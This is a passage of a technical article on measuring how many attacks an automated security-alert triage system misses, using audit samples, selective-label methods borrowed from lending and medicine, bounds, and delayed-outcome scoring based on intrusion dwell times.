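The remedy is an audit sample, a set of closed alerts that the SOC picks at random, with known probabilities, and investigates in full. Cronin and Vickers suggest the equivalent for medicine but warn that it would put people with no sign of disease through unnecessary procedures. Investigating a harmless alert takes analysts' time but doesn't injure anyone, so a SOC can use this method more freely than a hospital can.

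*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for software that searches medical records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers check every patient whom the software flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. The method needs no assumption about why some patients were checked, because the researchers set each patient's probability of being checked. It does assume that the reviewers are always right.

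That assumption is hard for a SOC to meet. If investigators recognise only four in five of the hidden attacks they are given, the estimate will be about a fifth too low. Mistaking harmless alerts for attacks can matter even more. If investigators make that mistake with one in 500 harmless alerts, an audit of 500 will produce about one false find, and in this example it can expect to find about one real attack. A second team should therefore confirm every attack the audit finds. The evaluator should count undetermined alerts once as attacks and once as harmless, as in adjudication.

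### How much an audit can establish

One attack in 500 alerts is a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005% to 1.1%. For the 9,850 alerts that both sides closed, that means between 0.5 and 109 hidden attacks. The system caught 45 of the 55 known attacks, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% (45 / 164) to 81% (45 / 55.5). The 60% estimate is almost exactly right only because the example assumes the audit found about as many attacks as a typical sample would.

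If the audit finds no attacks, the evaluator can use the rule of three. If a share *p* of the closed alerts are attacks, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so finding none in *n* alerts shows with 95% confidence that the share is below 3/*n*. For 500 alerts, the limit is 0.6%, or 59 hidden attacks, so the system's sensitivity could still be as low as 39%.

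The 3/*n* limit has a 5% chance of error, all on one side, whereas the interval for one find has 2.5% on each side. Using 2.5% for no finds as well raises the limit to about 3.7/*n*, or 73 hidden attacks.

Both calculations assume an infinite number of closed alerts, but the number is finite, so each alert auditors check leaves fewer to be uncertain about. If they check a fraction *f* of the alerts and find no attacks, the chance that they missed all *K* hidden attacks is roughly (1 − *f*)ᴷ. The limit is the largest *K* for which this chance is at least 5%. For an audit of 500 out of 9,850 alerts, this correction lowers the limit from 59 to 57. If that audit finds one attack, the correction changes the interval from 0.5–109 to 1–106. For an audit of half the alerts that finds none, it lowers the limit from 6 to 4, and if auditors check every alert, the limit is zero. The correction therefore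 makes little difference unless the audit covers a large share of the alerts.

These limits make it hard for a SOC to prove that its misses are rare. To show that fewer than one closed alert in 10,000 is an attack, it would have to fully investigate 30,000 closed alerts and find no attacks, which would take 15,000 hours at half an hour each. Measuring the rate precisely would require finding many attacks, and even 20 would leave an interval from about 40% below the estimate to 55% above it.

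A smaller audit can still catch a system that misses many attacks. If 2% of closed alerts were attacks, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include several. The SOC can also spread the audit over time. If it checks 100 random closed alerts a week and finds no attacks in a year, that would show that fewer than one closed alert in about 1,700 was an attack. The system has to stay the same throughout, as in a silent run.

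Audits count alerts, but a SOC also wants to know how many intrusions it missed. If an audit samples 5% of closed alerts, it has about a 65% chance of picking at least one alert from an intrusion that set off 20 of them, but only a 5% chance if the intrusion set off one. Most of the intrusions an audit finds are therefore likely to be ones that set off many alerts. When investigators find an intrusion, they should look for all the other closed alerts it caused, so that the evaluator can calculate how likely the audit was to find that intrusion and weight it accordingly.

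### Sampling the riskier closures more heavily

A SOC can often tell that some closed alerts are more likely than others to be attacks, for example because the system nearly escalated them or because they involve an administrator's account. Suppose it puts 850 of the 9,850 closed alerts in a riskier group, which contains 17 of the 20 hidden attacks, and the other 9,000 contain three. It then picks 250 alerts at random from each group, instead of 500 from the whole pile.

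The auditors then have to weight each attack they find by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. Each sampled alert represents 850 / 250 = 3.4 alerts in the riskier group and 9,000 / 250 = 36 in the larger group. A typical audit would find five attacks in the riskier group and none in the other, giving an estimate of 5 × 3.4 = 17 hidden attacks and a sensitivity of about 62%. Sampling the groups separately reduces the standard error of the estimated number of hidden attacks from about 19 under the simple random design to about 12, with no extra investigations.

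The audit has about an 8% chance of also finding one of the three attacks in the larger group. That find would count as 36 attacks, more than twice as much as the other five finds combined. The estimate would rise from 17 hidden attacks to 53, and the estimated sensitivity would fall from 62% to 42%. The auditors shouldn't discard such a find as an outlier, because the method is right on average only if they count it in full. But they should report it separately so that readers can see how much of the estimate depends on one alert.

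Even if all 250 alerts investigated from the larger group are clean, the rule of three implies that its 9,000 alerts could still contain as many as 108 attacks. An interval that allows for this would be no narrower than the one from the simple random sample. A larger audit can narrow the interval, as the next table shows for 2,000 investigations.

| How the SOC picks 2,000 closed alerts | Typical finds | 95% interval for hidden attacks | System's sensitivity |
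|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 9,850 | 4 | 7 to 47 | 44% to 73% |
| All 850 riskier ones and 1,150 of the others | 17 and 0 | 17 to 43 | 46% to 62% |

Most of the improvement comes from determining whether each alert in the riskier group was an attack. The upper limit on hidden attacks barely changes, because it depends on how many of the other 9,000 alerts the auditors check.

Tang and colleagues suggest starting with a small random sample to test whether the grouping is useful. If it is, they would divide the remaining checks among the groups in proportion to each group's size times its estimated standard deviation, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when a share *p* of the group are missed cases. This formula would put about 210 of the 500 checks in the riskier group and 290 in the other, given the true rates in the example, so an even split is close to optimal. In their simulations, the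 approach produced smaller errors and narrower intervals when missed cases were concentrated in certain groups, but made little difference when the risk scores were weak.

The SOC has to define the groups before anyone sees the audit results, and every closed alert, even one that seems obviously harmless, needs some chance of being picked for the audit. If the groups are based on the system's own scores, an attack that the system confidently mistakes for routine activity will be in the low-risk group, so leaving that group out would hide the system's worst mistakes.

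### Treating "no incident since" as proof

In differential verification, everyone gets checked, but some people get a weaker check than others. A well-known example is the Prospective Investigation of Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis (PIOPED), which studied how well a lung scan detects blood clots. The definitive test was angiography, in which doctors inject dye into the lung's arteries and take X-rays. According to *The Prospective Investigation of Pulmonary Embolism*, patients with abnormal scans had angiography, and the researchers followed all patients for a year.

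Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the 131 patients whose scans were normal or nearly normal. Angiography settled the status of 57. The other 74 had no angiogram but showed no sign of a clot during the year. Five patients with normal or nearly normal scans had clots, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the study. Such a scan was therefore right 91% of the time among the 57, and 96% of the time when the 74 were added as free of clots.

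*Value of the ventilation/perfusion scan in acute pulmonary embolism* (1990) concludes that the true figure was between 91% and 96%, probably closer to 96%. A year without symptoms is good evidence that a patient had no clot, but a small clot could have cleared up without treatment. The 57 patients may also have had angiography because they seemed more ill, in which case 91% would be too low. The paper also reports a sensitivity of 98%, counting any abnormal scan as positive. The sensitivity would be about 96% if clots were as common in the patients without angiograms as in those with the same type of scan who had them.

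A weaker check on negative results usually makes a test look better, because it misses some of the cases that the test missed and so inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Pavlou and colleagues cite two reviews that measured this effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, a single number that combines sensitivity and specificity. In one review, ratios in studies with differential verification were 2.2 times as high as those in other studies. In the other, they were 1.6 times as high, which could have been due to chance.

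But *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* cautions that the error can go in either direction. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* describes a study of bowel disease in children that followed those at low risk for a year instead of giving them an endoscopy. Follow-up could miss children who had the disease, but it could also pick up mild cases that an endoscopy at the start would have missed and that only became obvious as symptoms worsened.

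A SOC does the same thing when it investigates escalated alerts but counts a closed alert as harmless because no incident has followed. Suppose later incidents reveal four of the 20 hidden attacks in the running example. The SOC would know of 59 attacks, 45 of which the system had escalated, and would calculate a sensitivity of 76% instead of 60%. Waiting longer might reveal more, but some would probably stay hidden. An intruder may copy what they want and leave, or someone may replace the infected laptop for an unrelated reason and remove the evidence.

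"No incident since" is also weaker evidence than a year without symptoms, because many intruders try to hide their activity. When an incident does follow, it may be unrelated to the closed alert. For example, a machine can raise a harmless alert in March and be attacked in June. Investigators need to trace the June incident back to its origin before the evaluator counts the March closure as a missed attack.

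The evaluator should record how the SOC established the status of each alert, and keep "investigated and found harmless" separate from "no incident since". The evaluator can then calculate sensitivity with and without the second group, as the PIOPED investigators did for their normal scans. To find out how much is missed by waiting for an incident, the SOC can draw its audit sample from the second group and investigate those alerts in full. It should do this before the logs expire, because without them an investigation is no stronger a check than waiting.

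## Judging cases whose outcome the human decision hid

A refused loan leaves no repayment history, so a lender's records show outcomes only for the loans it approved. Outcomes that exist only for cases decided one way are called selective labels, and lenders still have to judge new models on records that contain them. A SOC has the same problem with any old alert that nobody investigated and whose logs are gone.

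### Swap sets

Suppose a lender wants to replace its scorecard, the model that predicts which applicants will repay. Out of the same 2,000 applicants, the old and new scorecards would each accept 1,000, and 900 of those are the same people. The scorecards disagree on two groups of 100 applicants, called swap sets. The old scorecard accepted the first group, and the lender's records show that 15 of them defaulted. The new scorecard would reject that group and accept the second, which is an improvement only if fewer than 15 of the second group would default. The lender has no repayment history for anyone in the second group.

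In triage, escalation corresponds to acceptance, because it leads to an investigation that shows whether the alert was an attack.

| Lending | Triage | Outcome on file? |
|---|---|---|
| Old scorecard accepted, new one would refuse | Analysts escalated, system would close | Yes |
| Old scorecard refused, new one would accept | Analysts closed, system would escalate | No |
| Both refuse | Both close | No |

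In triage, therefore, the swap set that lacks outcomes is the alerts that only the system would escalate. This is fortunate, because the alerts that only the system would close are the more dangerous swap set, and analysts have already investigated those. A SOC can count from its records how many attacks its analysts caught that the system would miss, but not how many additional attacks the system would catch.

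In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts, the loss is 10 attacks and the gain is five. The SOC can learn the gain only by investigating the 50 alerts that only the system escalated, which would take about 25 hours at half an hour each.

### Reject inference

Lenders use the term "reject inference" for methods that estimate how refused applicants would have behaved if they had received a loan. The main methods rest on different assumptions about those applicants.

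Reweighting counts some accepted applicants more than once, so that they also represent similar applicants the lender refused. If a lender accepted 10 of 100 self-employed applicants, each counts as 10 people, and three defaults among them become an estimated 30 among the 100. This assumes that accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded details would repay equally often, which is the lending version of the Begg and Greenes assumption. The assumption fails if a loan officer picked the 10 with the best references and didn't record the references. Reweighting also fails if the lender never accepted anyone self-employed, because there is nobody to count more heavily.

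Self-labelling trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict which refused applicants would have defaulted, and then trains again as if those predictions were facts. It assumes that what the model learned from accepted applicants also holds for refused ones. If it doesn't, the second round of training reinforces the first model's mistakes. A variant called parcelling groups refused applicants by score and assumes a higher default rate in each group than the lender saw among accepted applicants with similar scores. Someone has to guess how much higher, and the accuracy of the result depends on that guess.

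Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, uses two equations. One predicts whether the lender accepts an applicant, and the other predicts whether the applicant repays. The model also estimates whether the parts the two equations leave unexplained are correlated. If people whom the lender unexpectedly accepted also repaid unexpectedly often, the lender probably knew something that isn't in the data, and the model lowers its forecast of repayment for the people refused. The model assumes a joint distribution for the unexplained parts, usually the normal. It works much better when the data include a variable that affects acceptance but not repayment, because otherwise the estimate can depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

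### A test on loans approved at random

In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues compared these methods on applications for small loans in Spain. The lender, Monedo, supplied 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 refused ones. It had also approved 1,967 at random, including people it would normally have refused, so the researchers could see how the whole range of applicants repaid. In the random group, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the applicants Monedo had chosen. In most earlier studies, researchers had tested reject inference only on accepted applicants, so they couldn't tell whether it worked for refused ones.

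The researchers tested the scorecard from each method in the table on the random loans. The last column is the share of bad loans among the applicants each scorecard would accept, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

| How the method treats refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Counts them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
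| Self-labelling with a fixed cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman's model, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods made almost no difference. The researchers' own method is a cautious form of self-labelling. It sets aside the refused applicants who are most and least like the accepted ones, labels only those whose outcomes a simple model predicts with the most confidence, and then trains a more powerful model on the result. It reduced bad loans by 1.8 percentage points, but the researchers tested it themselves, on data from one lender.

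Counting every refused applicant as bad gave the worst result. If Monedo accepted 30% of applicants, which is within the range it reported, about 22% of those it refused would have repaid. A SOC makes a similar assumption when it counts every closed alert as harmless, and the few alerts it mislabels this way are missed attacks.

Correcting the evaluation helped more than correcting the training. In Kozodoi and colleagues' Bayesian evaluation, the lender keeps the known outcomes of accepted applicants and gives each refused applicant a probability of default from an existing scorecard. A computer draws a random outcome for each refused applicant using that probability, calculates the new scorecard's performance, and repeats this until the average settles. Evaluating scorecards on accepted applicants alone gave AUC estimates that were off by about 0.12. Bayesian evaluation cut the error to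 0.01. For the share of bad loans, the error fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

They estimate the benefit on a $375 loan at $2.97 for better training and $29.27 for better evaluation, and describe the latter as an 8% improvement in profit. But $29.27 is 7.8% of $375, so the 8% looks like a share of the amount lent. The $29.27 also exceeds their stated maximum of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21. The two benefits aren't directly comparable, because the evaluation figure measures what a lender would gain by choosing a better acceptance rate. The errors reported in the previous paragraph are stronger evidence than these dollar figures.

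A SOC could copy the method by giving each closed alert a probability of being an attack, but the sensitivity estimate would depend almost entirely on that probability. For the 9,850 alerts that the analysts and the system both closed in the running example, an average probability of 0.1% implies that the system's sensitivity is 69%, and an average of 0.4% implies 48%. A score trained on escalated alerts gives little basis for choosing between these averages. A large enough audit would give a basis, but it would also estimate sensitivity directly, without those probabilities.

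### Information the analyst never recorded

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied how to evaluate a model when people decided partly on information missing from the data and their decisions also determined which outcomes anyone saw. A judge deciding on bail, for example, sees how the defendant behaves in court, which the data doesn't record. If the judge doesn't release the defendant, the court never learns whether they would have returned for trial. A security analyst may likewise know something the data doesn't show, such as hearing at lunch that a colleague is testing a backup server. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the system it is supposed to improve.

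Suppose two alerts about the backup server look identical in the logs. The analyst closes one because a colleague was running a test at the time, and escalates the other, which turns out to be an attack. Reweighting would treat the closed alert as equally likely to be an attack, because nothing on record distinguishes the two, and so would overestimate how many attacks the analyst missed. If the analyst had instead closed the alert because of a mistaken rumour, reweighting could underestimate the number.

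A model trained on such data also has a narrower scope than its users think. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that it estimates how likely an outcome is among the cases a human selected, not among all cases. A triage model trained only on investigated alerts learns which escalations turn out to be attacks, and may be badly wrong about the routine alerts that make up most of the queue. The paper suggests learning from human decisions where the humans are very confident and from outcomes elsewhere, although confident analysts can still share a mistake.

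### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. In a court that assigns defendants to judges at random, every judge sees a similar mix. The most lenient judge might release 90% of defendants, and the court knows which of those came back for trial. The model ranks these released defendants by risk, and the evaluator removes the riskiest until only 80% of the judge's original caseload remains released. The evaluator then compares the share who failed to return with the share for a stricter judge who released 80%. Everyone in the comparison was actually released, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done.

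For triage, the evaluator starts with the analyst who escalates most. In a hypothetical example, analysts A and B each received 10,000 alerts from the same queue.

| | Alerts escalated | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 200 | 30 |
| Analyst B | 100 | 22 |
| System, choosing from A's 200 | 100 | 27 |

The SOC investigated all 200 of A's escalations, so it knows that 27 of the 100 that the system kept were attacks, as were three of the 100 it dropped. The system would have halved the investigations and kept 90% of the attacks that A found, though with only 30 attacks the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 98%. This comparison works however the SOC assigned its alerts, because A and the system are judged on the same alerts.

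The comparison between the system and B depends on how alerts were assigned to the analysts. If A's and B's alerts contained about the same number of attacks, the system did better than B, catching 27 attacks to B's 22 with the same number of escalations. The unknown number of attacks that everyone missed doesn't affect this ratio. But if A's alerts included 23% more attacks than B's, that would account for the whole difference. This could happen if A works nights, when intruders expect less monitoring, or if A is a senior analyst who takes the alerts that look serious.

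The main requirement is therefore that alerts be assigned to analysts almost at random. Records from SOCs where analysts pick their own alerts can't be used for this comparison. Other SOCs give the next alert in the queue to whoever is free, which is closer to random within a shift. An evaluator can check whether analysts on the same shift received a similar mix of alert types, customers and severities, although a similar mix doesn't rule out hidden differences. Assigning alerts by lottery for a few months is better. Alerts from the same machine within a short period should go to the same analyst, because otherwise one analyst's discovery will influence another's decisions.

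The method also needs many attacks. If B and the system were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 27 to 22 would still occur by chance more than half the time. At the same ratio, they would need to find about 370 attacks between them before the difference was significant at the usual 5% level. The analysts must also differ in how much they escalate. If A had escalated only 110 alerts, the system would have had only 10 to remove and could hardly have shown an advantage over A.

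Contraction can't test the system on alerts that A closed. It tests A's first pass followed by the system's second, and a system working alone might pick quite different alerts from the full 10,000. This matters more in security than in court. If the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, the method leaves out the other 10%, but here it leaves out the 98% of alerts that A closed. The result would support using the system to filter what analysts escalate, but would provide very little evidence on whether to let it close alerts before an analyst sees them.

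### Differences in skill

Analysts may escalate different numbers of alerts because they have different thresholds or because some are better at recognising attacks. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated these explanations for radiologists who diagnose pneumonia, using the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. They allowed for differences in skill as well as preferences, whereas the usual approach assumes that decision-makers differ only in preferences, such as how willing they are to raise a false alarm.

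According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the study covered more than 4 million potential cases and compared how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia with how often they missed it. Skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

The same reasoning works in a SOC that assigns alerts at random. Analyst A found eight more attacks than B, so B probably missed about eight more than A, even though nobody knows how many either missed. A's extra escalations could explain that difference. But suppose a third analyst, C, also escalates 200 alerts from a similar queue and finds only 12 attacks. A lower threshold can't explain why C escalates twice as many alerts as B but finds far fewer attacks. If the pattern continued over a longer period, C would be less skilled at telling attacks from harmless activity.

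An evaluator who compares the system with the average analyst would miss this. A system that beats C may still be worse than A, so whether it improves the SOC depends on whose alerts it takes over. The SOC might also gain more from training C than from buying the system.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Random assignment can do more than rank analysts, but getting an exact figure from it requires strong assumptions. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe contraction as a heuristic and replace it with a formal method based on instrumental variables. An instrumental variable in this setting affects whether anyone sees an outcome but not the outcome itself. If the SOC assigns alerts at random, the choice of analyst is such a variable, because it affects whether an alert gets investigated but not whether it was an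 attack.

With two analysts, and no other information about the alerts, their formula for the share of alerts that are attacks comes down to:

(A's attacks − B's attacks) / (A's escalations − B's escalations) = (30 − 22) / (200 − 100) = 8%

An 8% attack rate across the whole queue would mean 800 attacks among 10,000 alerts, which is hard to believe when A found 30. If A escalated everything that B would have escalated plus 100 more, the 8% is the attack rate among those 100 extra alerts. It applies to the whole queue only if the unrecorded signs of an attack are unrelated to how much the analysts differ. But both analysts will escalate an obvious attack and close an obvious backup job, so they differ mostly on doubtful alerts. Applying the formula separately to each type of alert would help, but only if the types captured most of what makes an alert doubtful. Chen, Li and Mao call the assumptions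 behind an exact answer overly strong.

When those assumptions fail, the data still set limits, called bounds. Each extra assumption or piece of evidence can narrow them. The table applies this method to A's 10,000 alerts and to the 27 attacks that the system kept. It ignores sampling error except in the last row.

| What the SOC knows or assumes about the 9,800 alerts that A closed | Attacks among all 10,000 | Share kept by the system |
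|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 to 9,830 | 0.3% to 90% |
| They are attacks no more often than A's escalations were (15%) | 30 to 1,500 | 1.8% to 90% |
| They are attacks no more often than A's 100 extra escalations were (8%) | 30 to 814 | 3.3% to 90% |
| A random audit of 500 found no attacks | 30 to 89, at 95% confidence | 30% to 90% |

The assumptions in the second and third rows sound reasonable but leave a range too wide to use. The audit narrows it much further. The upper limit of 90% requires no assumption, because the SOC knows of three attacks that the system dropped. With random assignment, the evaluator can set a similar limit for B. B found 22 attacks in a queue that should have contained at least about 30, so its sensitivity was probably no higher than about 73%.

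Bounds can sometimes show which of two systems is better even when they are too wide to show how good either one is. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms judged on accuracy for each of two groups of people and on fairness between the groups. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they give a test of whether the current algorithm could be among the best available under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The work is theoretical so far, with software and applications to real data still in development.

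Liu, Molinari and Velez obtain a single answer only under two further conditions. Whether someone saw a case's outcome must depend only on recorded information, and every kind of case must have had some chance of its outcome being seen. Past triage records are unlikely to meet either condition, because analysts use knowledge they don't write down and close some types of alert every time. A random audit that gives every closed alert a chance of selection meets both conditions by design.

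### Letting refused cases through on purpose

Monedo's random loans are an example of deliberate exploration, accepting some cases that the normal policy would refuse in order to learn what happens. Such exploration can be expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed an average interest rate of 17.33% when they estimated profits on $375 loans. At that rate and loan size, if the lender loses half of what each defaulter owes, 1,967 loans with a 66% default rate would have lost about $80 each, or about $158,000 in total. Monedo's actual loss may have been quite different.

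A payment company can explore in the same way with transactions that its fraud filter would block. Suppose the filter would block 10,000 payments and the company lets a random 1% through. If 40 of those 100 turn out to be legitimate, about 4,000 of the 10,000 probably were, and the filter is blocking many honest customers. The cost of learning this is the 60 fraudulent payments the company let through.

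Without exploration, a model that learns from its own decisions may never discover some of its mistakes. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) notes that updating a model only on the people it accepted can lead to worse decisions, because the outcomes of everyone else stay hidden. For example, a triage system might see three harmless alerts from a new detection rule and then close every later alert from that rule. Nobody would investigate those alerts, so the system would get no evidence that could change its verdict.

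In security, exploration means having analysts investigate an audit sample of alerts that the system would have closed. This lets no attack through and may stop one. Randomly closing alerts that the system would have escalated would be dangerous and would teach the SOC nothing that an investigation couldn't. For a quarantined file, an analyst can find out what it does by opening it on an isolated machine, without releasing it to the intended recipient.

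Lenders also get more information from each random case. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random borrowers fell behind, which is more than enough to measure a default rate. Attacks are so rare among closed alerts that a SOC has to investigate far more cases to learn as much.

The SOC should draw these alerts before the system's verdict takes effect and mix them with ordinary escalations, so the investigators can't tell which alerts the system would have closed. An analyst who knew an alert was a random check would probably expect it to be harmless and spend less time on it.

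## Scoring decisions when the truth arrives late

Some outcomes are missing only because too little time has passed. Analysts may discover an intruder behind a closed alert next week, next year or never, and until then the closure looks correct. The verification delay is the time between a triage decision and the evidence that shows the alert's true status. Evaluators who score decisions too early count missed attacks as correct closures, but if they wait years for a reliable score, the system may no longer be in use.

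### How long intrusions stay hidden

Dwell time is the time from an attacker's first access to the discovery of the intrusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers intrusions that Google's incident-response business investigated in 2025, reports a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for equipment that can't run ordinary security software, lasted 393 days on average.

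Dwell time starts at the break-in, whereas verification delay starts at the triage decision, which follows an alert. If the alert comes ten days into a two-week intrusion, the SOC learns the truth four days after its decision. The delay can also be longer than the dwell time if the alert comes before the break-in. The NCSA intruder set off five scanning alerts about a month before breaking in. Even after someone discovers an intrusion, investigators may need weeks to trace it back to a particular closed alert.

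The 14-day median leaves out intrusions that nobody found and probably understates the delay for missed attacks. Victims discovered 52% of Mandiant's cases themselves, and some of those discoveries probably began when an analyst escalated the right alert. A missed attack has already passed triage, so it has to be discovered some other way.

Early results also depend heavily on attackers announcing their intrusions. Attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. A score calculated after a month will therefore reflect ransomware much better than espionage.

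Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations that keep logs for the usual 90 days can't see how an attacker got in nearly 400 days ago. A SOC that found such an attacker would know it had missed an intrusion, but not which alert it had wrongly closed, or whether there had been an alert at all. A SOC should therefore keep the evidence behind each closure for longer than it plans to wait for the outcome. A saved copy of each case, as in a silent run, needs far less storage than a full set of logs.

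### How long malware labels take to settle

If an alert concerns a suspicious file, antivirus companies may determine sooner whether it is malicious. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, cite research that followed new malware on VirusTotal for 30 days. Antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats, and the labels could take 20 or 30 days to settle. In other work cited there, the delay ranges from ten days to more than two years.

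Waiting doesn't settle every case. In *Don't Pick the Cherry*, Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2019) describe an Android app that every scanner on VirusTotal had passed in 2013. When they resubmitted it in late 2018, 17 of about 60 scanners flagged it, though several well-known products still passed it. A researcher who calls an app malicious if any scanner flags it would now change the label, but one who requires half the scanners to agree would still call it harmless. Salem and colleagues found that the accuracy of one detection system could range from 0.72 to 0.99 depending on the labelling rule, so an evaluator should choose the rule before looking at the results.

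Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, propose cutting a malware detector off from updates for about 100 days, collecting new files in the meantime, and then running the old detector on them. By then antivirus companies have had time to label the files, and the detector can't have learned about them from its vendor's updates, which protects against the label leakage that can spoil a replay. The newest files are a weak point, because a file that arrived on day 95 has had only five days to acquire a reliable label. A tester could wait another month before scoring.

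A SOC can copy the method by freezing its triage system, but it will collect far fewer cases. Berlin and Saxe calculate that a tester needs about 10,000 malicious files to measure a detection rate accurately, but NCSA recorded only 11 true attacks in about five years.

Late labels can change which system looks best. Ceschin and colleagues ran two versions of a malware detector on about 350,000 Android apps in date order. One version included a drift detector, which replaces the model when its error rate changes. This version did much better with immediate labels, but when labels arrived one day late, its precision fell by half and the simpler version did better overall. A SOC choosing between triage systems that learn from outcomes should therefore test them with realistic label delays.

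### Waiting a fixed time before scoring

Lenders deal with late outcomes by letting loans age before scoring them. In Monedo's data, a loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind, so a two-month-old loan couldn't be bad yet. To keep its newest loans from looking safer than they are, a lender can group loans by the month it made them and score each group at a fixed age, such as one year. That age is the maturity window. A SOC can do the same with each week's triage decisions. It should assign a missed attack to the week of the decision rather than the week of discovery, because otherwise an old system's mistakes may count against its replacement.

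Breast screening has a natural maturity window, the gap between appointments, which is two or three years in many programmes. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear mammogram but before the next appointment. Some interval cancers were already visible on the earlier mammogram and others developed later, so radiologists can look at it again to tell which. A programme can compare two ways of reading mammograms by counting interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, without giving biopsies to women whose results were clear.

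This works well where a cancer registry records diagnoses from every hospital. A SOC has no such registry, but it can imitate the next screening appointment by having analysts search all its systems for intruders on a fixed schedule, even when nothing looks wrong.

How long to wait before scoring a decision depends on how quickly missed attacks are discovered. The simplest assumption is that an undiscovered attack has the same chance of discovery every day, so delays follow an exponential distribution. If the median delay is *m* days, the share of missed attacks discovered within *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

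The table applies this to the invented queue of 10,000 alerts. The system caught 45 of the 55 known attacks and missed all 20 hidden ones, so its true sensitivity is 45/75, or 60%. The table uses Mandiant's median dwell times as verification delays and assumes that all 20 hidden attacks eventually surface.

| Age of the decisions | Surfaced if the median is 14 days | Apparent sensitivity | Surfaced if the median is 122 days | Apparent sensitivity |
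|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 77% | 64% | 16% | 77% |
| 90 days | 99% | 60% | 40% | 71% |
| 180 days | Over 99.9% | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| 365 days | Nearly 100% | 60% | 87% | 62% |

A 90-day window is long enough for the faster attacks, but discovering 95% of the slower ones would take about 17 months. If BRICKSTORM intrusions followed the same kind of curve with an average delay of 393 days, only about 60% would be discovered within a year.

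With slow attacks, the newest decisions always look best. A manager who compared last month's apparent sensitivity of 77% with last year's 62% would think the system had improved, even though it hadn't changed. Comparing every batch at the same age prevents this mistake.

One exponential curve can't describe a mixture of fast and slow attacks. With a 14-day median, the curve predicts that only 0.24% of attacks stay hidden for more than 122 days. But half of espionage cases stay hidden at least that long, so if espionage made up a tenth of attacks, the true share would be about 5% or more, which is 20 times the prediction. An evaluator should use separate curves for different kinds of attack and show how the results change with the assumed mix.

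No single window suits every attack, so a SOC could score each batch after 30, 90 and 365 days and mark the earlier scores as provisional. The US Federal Reserve recommended a similar approach to banks in SR 11-7, its 2011 guidance on model risk. For models that forecast far ahead, it advised banks to watch early-warning measures soon after introducing the model, then compare forecasts with actual outcomes once enough had accumulated. The guidance that applies to banks may have changed since, but the advice suits triage either way.

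### Estimating the misses still to come

An evaluator can estimate the total number of misses without waiting for them all to surface, by dividing the number discovered so far by the share expected to have surfaced by then. With a median discovery time of 122 days, that share is 0.157 after 30 days, so about three of the 20 hidden attacks will have surfaced. Dividing 3 by 0.157 gives an estimate of 19 hidden attacks and a sensitivity of 61%, close to the true 60%.

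The estimate depends heavily on the assumed delay. An evaluator who used the 14-day median would divide by 0.774 instead, get about four hidden attacks, and estimate sensitivity at 76%. Chance also affects the estimate, because each discovery after 30 days counts as more than six attacks. With the correct median, the estimated sensitivity would be 73% if one attack had surfaced instead of three, and 52% if five had.

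A SOC can't safely take the median delay from its recent incidents either, because it knows only about those that have already surfaced. If the true median is 122 days and the SOC looks at decisions from exactly 90 days ago, the misses it has discovered so far will have a median delay of about 39 days. It would conclude that attacks surface much faster than they do, and would then scale up too little. Older batches are safer for estimating delays, provided the speed of discovery hasn't changed since.

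Scaling up also accounts only for attacks that will eventually surface. If five of the 20 left no evidence that would lead to their discovery, a perfect correction for delay would still estimate only 15 hidden attacks and a sensitivity of 64%. An audit sample could find some of those five, but only if the SOC still had their logs.

### A model of delayed confirmation

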